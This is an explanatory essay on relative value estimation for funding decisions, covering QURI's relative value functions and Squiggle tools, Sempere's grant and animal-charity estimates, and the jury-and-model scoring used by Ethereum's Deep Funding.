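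Better definitions don't help when the uncertainty is moral. Brian Tomasik's essay on the website Reducing Suffering compares making one human happy with making two elephants happy. If happiness is a known function of the brain, the uncertainty is factual and the possible values can be averaged. When the human's happiness is 1 and the elephants' combined happiness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the elephants' average is 1.25, so making them happy is better. If the 0.5 and the 2 instead come from two moral theories, each theory's numbers can be multiplied by any positive constant without changing how it ranks the options. Multiplying the first theory's numbers by 1,000 makes the averages 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants, which reverses the result. Tomasik would rather let the theories bargain over resources than average them.

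The essay *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* is more optimistic about comparing species. It discusses a case from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, in which a chicken's welfare is equally likely to matter 1% as much as a human's or not at all. If the value of human welfare is fixed at 1, the chicken's averages 0.5% of that, which is enough to justify spending a lot on chickens. If the chicken's is fixed at 1 instead, the human's is either 100 or astronomically large, and chickens get almost no money. The essay argues for fixing the human value, because people know what welfare is worth from their own experience and are unsure how much of the same thing chickens have. That is plausible for pain, but the essay grants that the problem returns when someone is unsure how different human goods, such as pleasure and satisfied preferences, compare.

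QURI had both human and chicken QALYs on its list, so an estimator would have to choose. Squiggle will run either version, and a reader who sees only the ratios won't know which one the estimator picked.

### Worthless and harmful items

If chickens might not matter at all, the ratio of human to chicken welfare also involves dividing by zero. Negative values cause problems too, as they did in Sempere's second experiment. The code for the risks has to multiply a positive range by −1, and a ratio of −10 could mean that X does good and Y does harm, or the reverse.

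Gooen therefore described three forms of the function. The univariate form returns one distribution for the ratio, as above. The bivariate form returns a pair of linked distributions, like the ratio 5:8, which is equivalent to 50:80. The multivariate form takes a list of items and returns linked distributions for all of them.

His example is clean meat, which is grown from cells without slaughtering animals. Two modellers agree on the relative size of two clean-meat projects' effects, but one suspects that clean meat does net harm because of its effects on insects. The table adds some numbers and a third item, a cash grant that both modellers consider good.

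| Form | Returns | Modeller who expects good | Modeller who expects harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | A / B | 3 | 3 |
| Bivariate | A : B | 3 : 1 | −3 : −1 |
| Multivariate | A : B : cash | 3 : 1 : 0.5 | −3 : −1 : 0.5 |

Gooen thought the ambiguity of the univariate form could sometimes be an advantage, since it shows what the two modellers agree on. But it can mislead a funder, because it doesn't show that the first modeller would fund A, while the second would fund neither project and thinks A is the worse of the two.

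The univariate form is the easiest to read, and Gooen expected to keep it for display even where the underlying model used another form. He acknowledges in his comparison of the formats that a plain list in a single unit handles zero and negative values, which the univariate ratio does not. The joint forms also handle these values, but their code is harder to write and their output is harder to use.

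### Combining functions and valuing sets

Different people could write functions for different items and combine them, provided the functions overlap. If one covers malaria charities and $1, and another covers AI papers and $1, the ratio of a charity to a paper is the charity's value in dollars divided by the paper's. Gooen called this an approximation. The two functions draw their samples independently, so any uncertainty about the dollar that they share won't cancel. If the functions had two items in common, the ratio could be calculated through each and the results compared. When Squiggle Hub opened, its models couldn't yet import each other's code, so users had to copy and paste it. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* also warned that its support for relative values was experimental and partly broken.

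Estimators don't have to agree on a unit before they start. They can compare projects with each other first and later add a QALY or a dollar as another item.

Gooen also expected ratios to work well when people disagree. Two people who disagree about the relative importance of climate change and nuclear war may still agree about how the climate projects compare, so only the factor joining the two groups has to change. He conceded that a system of several units would do the same if someone had chosen the clusters well. Both approaches depend on people agreeing within a cluster, and in Sempere's first experiment Zhang and Yagudin couldn't agree about a single forum post.

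The function could take more detailed inputs than names. Gooen imagined asking it to compare £52 of extra income for someone earning £57,000 with a 12.3% chance of death for a 45-year-old. This would build in the rules for extrapolation that Johnston found missing and make the context explicit. Another input could state whose values to use, such as those of a Republican or a Democratic voter. Even for the same items, the comparison depends on how value is defined. A party has only negative value if all that counts is the risk of catching Covid, but a measure of overall wellbeing also includes the fun.

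A further extension would compare sets of projects:

`fn([project1, project2, project7], [project5, project6])`

Projects overlap, so their values don't add up. Suppose projects 1 and 7 are perfect substitutes: each is worth 10 alone, and the two together are also worth 10. Removing either one loses nothing, so each has a counterfactual value of zero while the other exists. Shapley values, a standard way to divide the credit, average what each project adds over every order in which the projects could have arrived. Here, that gives 5 each.

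Two unrelated projects worth 5 each have the same Shapley values as two interchangeable projects that are worth 10 whether one or both go ahead. A funder who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell that cancelling one project loses 5 in the first case and nothing in the second. A function that gives a value for every set of projects keeps this difference, and anyone can calculate the Shapley values from it, but not the other way round. However, twenty projects have more than a million sets. Gooen admitted that precise estimates would be hard to provide and hoped that simple approximations would often be good enough. Even the basic code would need changes to handle a very large list, because it calculates every item whenever someone asks about two.

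## Using relative values to choose what to fund

QURI wanted relative value functions to cover far more than nine grants. Gooen's 2023 proposal, *Relative Value Functions*, lists very large goals, such as estimating the total value of all effective-altruist projects or the value of every political bill being considered in the United States. A donor choosing among researchers in the same field would be a more immediate user, because expressing value in a single unit loses the most information in comparisons like these.

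An organisation could also compare its own programmes. In one commenter's example, the Centre for Effective Altruism compares two regional conferences by the connections people made there, and two forum posts by how much readers engaged with them. The only difficult guess left is how many posts a conference is worth.

Gooen conceded that this is still cost-benefit analysis, so every item needs a clear alternative. It makes sense to ask how much better one presidential candidate would be than another, but not what a candidate is worth in isolation.

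### Scoring forecasters on a few pairs

Gooen also hoped that forecasters would write these functions and earn a score for them. Each forecaster would submit a function covering every item, and a panel of experts or community members would judge a small sample of pairs. The score could be the logarithm of the probability density that the function assigned to the panel's answer.

Suppose one forecaster gives a range of 1 to 10 for the ratio between two projects' values, and another gives 1 to 1,000. If the panel's answer is 5, the first forecaster gave it 3.6 times as much probability density as the second. If the answer is 50, the second gave it almost 800 times as much as the first. A forecaster who gives a narrow range therefore loses much more if it is wrong than they gain if it is right.

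Sampling greatly reduces the panel's work. There are 70,125 possible pairs among 375 grants, but a panel might judge only fifty, and forecasters who don't know which fifty have to take care over all of them. The weakness is that forecasters are scored against the panel's answers, which may be wrong. If a panel overrates famous organisations, a forecaster scores better by copying the mistake than by correcting it. The researchers in QURI's own experiments often contradicted themselves, so they would have made an inconsistent panel.

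### The cost of valuing every grant

Sempere estimated that his experiment with the nine AI safety grants took 20 to 40 hours of work, including his own preparation and write-up, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. He guessed that effective-altruist funders make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, so valuing all of them would take the equivalent of half to two full-time workers, which was less than he had expected. He assumed that the time grows in proportion to the number of grants, because evaluators can sort grants into groups, compare them within each group, and then compare the best grant from each. He thought further work on the method might reduce the time to an hour per grant.

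His figure mostly leaves out the time it takes to learn about a grant. He chose people who already knew something about Open Philanthropy's grants, because the research would otherwise have taken too long, but few people know anything about 1,000 grants. The figure is also for estimates no better than the ones he got, in which a researcher's two intervals for a grant often didn't overlap.

Lifland, commenting on the experiment, was more excited about evaluating whole organisations and research agendas in depth than about making shallow estimates for every grant. One participant wanted much more data. To evaluate a programme such as one that funds ten people, they would ideally have a table of everything those people produced, with comments from others in the field. The experiment partly supports Lifland's view, because many of the researchers put most of the value in a single grant, and a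 funder gains more from being right about that grant than from ranking the ones near zero. Quick ratios could still help identify which grant deserves the closer look.

### Estimating GovAI directly

The main alternative that Sempere considered was to follow the path by which a project has its effect and put a number on each step. His example was GovAI, the Oxford group behind the research on the global politics of AI. In his story, GovAI influences DeepMind, a company in Britain, which then builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) more safely. He gave single figures first and then ranges:

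| Step | Single figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% |
| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 points, from 50% to 55% | 0.1 to 10 points |

The point estimates multiply to 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00162, a reduction in existential risk of about 0.16%, or 16 basis points. Sempere reported 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%, although the 0.05 already accounts for the full rise from 50% to 55%.

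He printed 0.52% for the ranges and remarked that a sixfold difference between the two methods was not very surprising. But his code gives an average of about 0.052%, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. With both results corrected, the estimate from ranges is about a third of the estimate from single figures, instead of six times as large.

His conclusion still holds despite these mistakes. He cited an estimate by Zhang that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01%. At that price, even a 0.052% reduction is worth $520 million to $5.2 billion. Open Philanthropy's grant was $429,770, though the 0.052% estimate covers all of GovAI's work.

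The five-point rise matters most, and Sempere had little evidence for it. His main evidence was that Allan Dafoe, from GovAI, had become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. He could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from under half a point to over five. Lifland thought the calculation was too optimistic and modelled the wrong path to impact, because he expected GovAI to do most of its good by building up the field of AI governance. Sempere replied that a rough estimate was still meaningful.

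Lifland could make this objection because the steps were written out, which also makes the arithmetic mistakes easy to find. When a researcher gives the same grant 71 points out of 100, readers have no steps to check. Sempere also found the direct method much easier to scrutinise. He preferred it for important decisions partly because he had become more convinced that people could estimate existential risk reduction directly and meaningfully with some resources, where he had earlier thought it might take too many. He kept ratios for smaller decisions, since a small grant may not have a written account of how it is supposed to work, and writing one could take too long.

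He had used ratios this way in 2022 to compare career options for someone he was talking to. He put the options in a spreadsheet, valued them relative to one another, and used Squiggle to combine the numbers, all in ten minutes. He found ratios much quicker to use than a concrete unit, but more error-prone and harder to interpret, improve or disagree with.

Researchers can also use each of the two methods to check the other. In the 2022 experiment, researchers compared the grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work, and one guessed that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03%. By that guess, the corrected figures for GovAI are equivalent to 1.7 or 5.4 years of his work, a claim that people who know both GovAI and his work could debate.

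### Animal charities

*Relative values for animal suffering and ACE Top Charities* (Sempere, 2023) combines direct and relative estimates in one model. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recommends charities that help animals, and Sempere wanted to show it an alternative to the rubric it used at the time to score them. He estimated the value of a year of life for fish, chickens, pigs and cows in human QALYs, and used those values to estimate three reference projects directly. He then valued the remaining charities relative to those three.

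His estimate for a year of a farmed cow's life is a bell curve with an 80% chance of lying between −0.2 and 0.1 human QALYs. This implies about a one-in-three chance that the cow's life is worth living. The choice affects every later estimate that involves cows, because raising fewer of them does harm in about a third of the draws.

The Fish Welfare Initiative was one of the reference projects. Sempere estimated that the charity might have helped 1 to 2 million fish and as many shrimp, and guessed that it had improved their lives by 5 to 50% of a lifetime. He treated all the fish as salmon because the data were easy to find. To convert a share of a lifetime into a value, the code should apparently multiply the value of a year by the length of the life, but it divides instead. For a fish that lives two years, the result is a quarter of what it should be.

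Most of the other estimates contain much less information. Half of the estimate for Compassion USA is the value of the Open Wing Alliance, another reference project, multiplied by a range of 0.05 to 10. The other half applies a similar range to a blend of all three reference projects. Readers can learn little from a range this wide except that the charity is probably comparable to the others.

The blends also make it harder to preserve correlations, as Sempere warned. In two thirds of the draws, the Good Food Institute is worth 0.01 to 2 times as much as Beyond Burgers, whatever Beyond Burgers are worth. When the two are compared, the uncertainty about Beyond Burgers' value cancels only if the blend keeps each draw in its original position.

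Sempere called the estimates "admittedly mediocre" and gave them at most one star out of five. They represented his own values after brief reflection. Someone from the Fish Welfare Initiative commented that the charity's place in the ranking, roughly ten times less effective than the best organisations, seemed about right. It is reassuring when a charity accepts an unflattering estimate, but this was only an impression. Sempere replied that a factor of ten wasn't much for numbers this speculative.

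He published the model in a QURI web app that could compare every item with every other, compare them all with one reference item, or plot each item's value against its uncertainty. Users could edit the code, though slowly. Squiggle Hub opened that August with a partly broken, undocumented version of the feature, which QURI said it was working to improve. In the headlines for the next few releases in its newsletter, The QURI Medley, QURI mentioned private models, calculators and experimental imports, but not relative values.

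### Functions and language models

In 2024, Gooen extended the idea of panel-scored functions to forecasting in general, under the name "scorable functions". A forecaster would submit a program instead of a number. The program might start an event's probability at 90% in January and lower it to 10% by December, or take a country and a year and return a life expectancy. His examples still included the old plan, as a question about how valuable a person of any given background would judge every project funded by Open Philanthropy to be after 1,000 hours of reflection.

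A commenter objected that writing forecasts as functions is hard even for good programmers. He expected life expectancy to follow its recent trend, with a jump of three years in rich countries around 2030 when someone cures cancer, and a smaller jump in poor countries two years later. He thought a sentence expressed this better than code. Gooen answered that nobody could score the sentence, because it included no uncertainty for any part of the forecast. He also gave a version of it to a language model, which produced usable Squiggle code with almost no changes.

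Gooen later became much less keen on the idea because of language models. He came to expect that people would ask a model for a forecast whenever they needed one, and that evaluators could rate the model itself instead of storing and scoring thousands of functions. He still thought a function could sometimes be a good form for a model's answer, because it would help with consistency. A model that values $1 and $5 in separate conversations can give inconsistent answers, just as a person can when scoring them on different days, whereas a single function has to use the same assumptions for both.

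QURI's tool Squiggle AI uses a language model to write Squiggle code from a plain-language request. Gooen found that it cut the time he needed to build a model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes. Each run cost $0.10 to $0.35. The 2023 proposal listed the need for specialised programming as a main drawback of relative value functions, and AI has removed most of that need.

The value judgements didn't improve in the same way. QURI warned that Squiggle AI was overconfident and often gave very different answers when asked the same question again. In one run, it estimated that smoking gives a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in social capital, which QURI called clearly overconfident. QURI had no overall measure of the tool's accuracy, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things people ask about.

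In June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would stop software development and research, and that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Squiggle Hub will keep running, with money committed for at least four years of basic maintenance. He said that funders had mostly moved to areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had each been interested in QURI's kind of work, but both programmes closed fairly quickly.

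### Deep Funding

Deep Funding, a project outside effective altruism, has come closer to Gooen's panel-scored plan. It divides money among the open-source software projects that the Ethereum blockchain relies on. Jurors compare two projects and say which is more valuable to Ethereum, and by what factor. Other people build AI models that give every project a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. As *Deep Funding* explains, the models that best match the jurors' judgments on a sample of projects set the weights for every project.

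One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes how the scoring works. For projects A and B, the error is:

error = log(weight of A ÷ weight of B) − log(juror's ratio)

A Huber loss then squares small errors but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size, so a single wild answer from a juror has less effect. Another entrant in the same thread describes a score that adds up the absolute differences between the model's weights and weights derived from the jury's votes. This is closer to what a funder cares about because, if the jury is right, half of that sum is the share of the money that goes to the wrong projects. The log-ratio score penalizes confusing $350 with $700 as much as confusing $35,000 with $70,000.

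In a trial in late 2025, expert jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects, and the winning model's weights determined each project's share of the funds. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes the next round, which has $350,000 for 98 projects and the software they depend on. In this round, a prediction market sets the weights. Traders buy shares in a project if they think its weight is too low, and the jurors' judgements later determine who profits. A team that buys shares in its own project to push up its weight loses money if the jurors disagree. A project with a weight of 0.1 gets $35,000, and if the market puts its originality at 80%, it keeps $28,000 and the other $7,000 goes to the software it is built from.

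The 98 projects make 4,753 pairs, and the organisers had collected about 200 comparisons when they described the round. Gooen wanted sampling to reduce the number of comparisons needed in this way. But each entry is a list of single numbers, with no ranges or correlations, so Deep Funding tests ratios as a way to score estimates, not to record uncertainty.

### How reliable the jurors were

*Deep Funding jury analysis* (2025) covers 611 early judgements by 51 jurors. For the varied software that Ethereum's main projects depend on, two jurors who saw the same pair picked the same winner 89% of the time. For the main projects, which are more alike, they agreed only 63% of the time. With just 60 such pairs, that is about two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The jurors agreed least when comparing similar projects, which is where value ratios were supposed to be most useful.

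The analysis also found little sign that longer thinking led to better decisions, and it recommended more and faster votes. The data don't justify this recommendation, because the analysis inferred thinking time from the gaps between votes and had no measure of whether a vote was correct.

Allan Niemerg, who built a later voting app for the project, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial typically called one project five times as valuable as another. When he fitted one set of weights to all the answers, the typical ratio was only 1.8, so he concluded that jurors exaggerate differences about threefold. But disagreement between jurors could explain most of the gap without any exaggeration. Jurors disagreed about the winner 40% of the time, which is what would happen if each picked the group's favourite 72% of the time. If they all answered "five times", the geometric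 mean of the favourite's advantage would be 5 to the power of 0.72 − 0.28, or about 2.

A single answer could also change how a lot of money was distributed. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After Niemerg reconciled this with the other answers, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding, a result the juror could not have foreseen.

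Jurors liked the AI-written project summaries in Niemerg's app. The app also shows them an AI's choice of winner and ratio, which can anchor their answers, as Sempere's briefing may have done. The AI took its suggestions from one model builder's existing weights and was told to depart from them less than 10% of the time. This gives models with similar weights an advantage when the jurors' answers decide who did best.

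Language models can predict these jurors fairly well even without influencing them. An entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* had nine models make 612 comparisons, and at one point held first place on the public leaderboard. A model can match a jury and still be wrong about value, and models have biases of their own. When Niemerg had a model imitate individual jurors, the model favoured whichever project came first alphabetically and kept giving "five times" as its answer.

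Human judgement was still the hardest thing to get. An AI agent sorted through 13,099 possible links between projects and the software they use for about $10 to $15, but a public launch that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin shared with his followers produced only about twenty jurors who finished the task. The best answers came from talking a project's maintainers through the task in person. Niemerg now recommends funding a project only if someone connected with it completes the comparisons. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also be helping to decide how much their own project gets.
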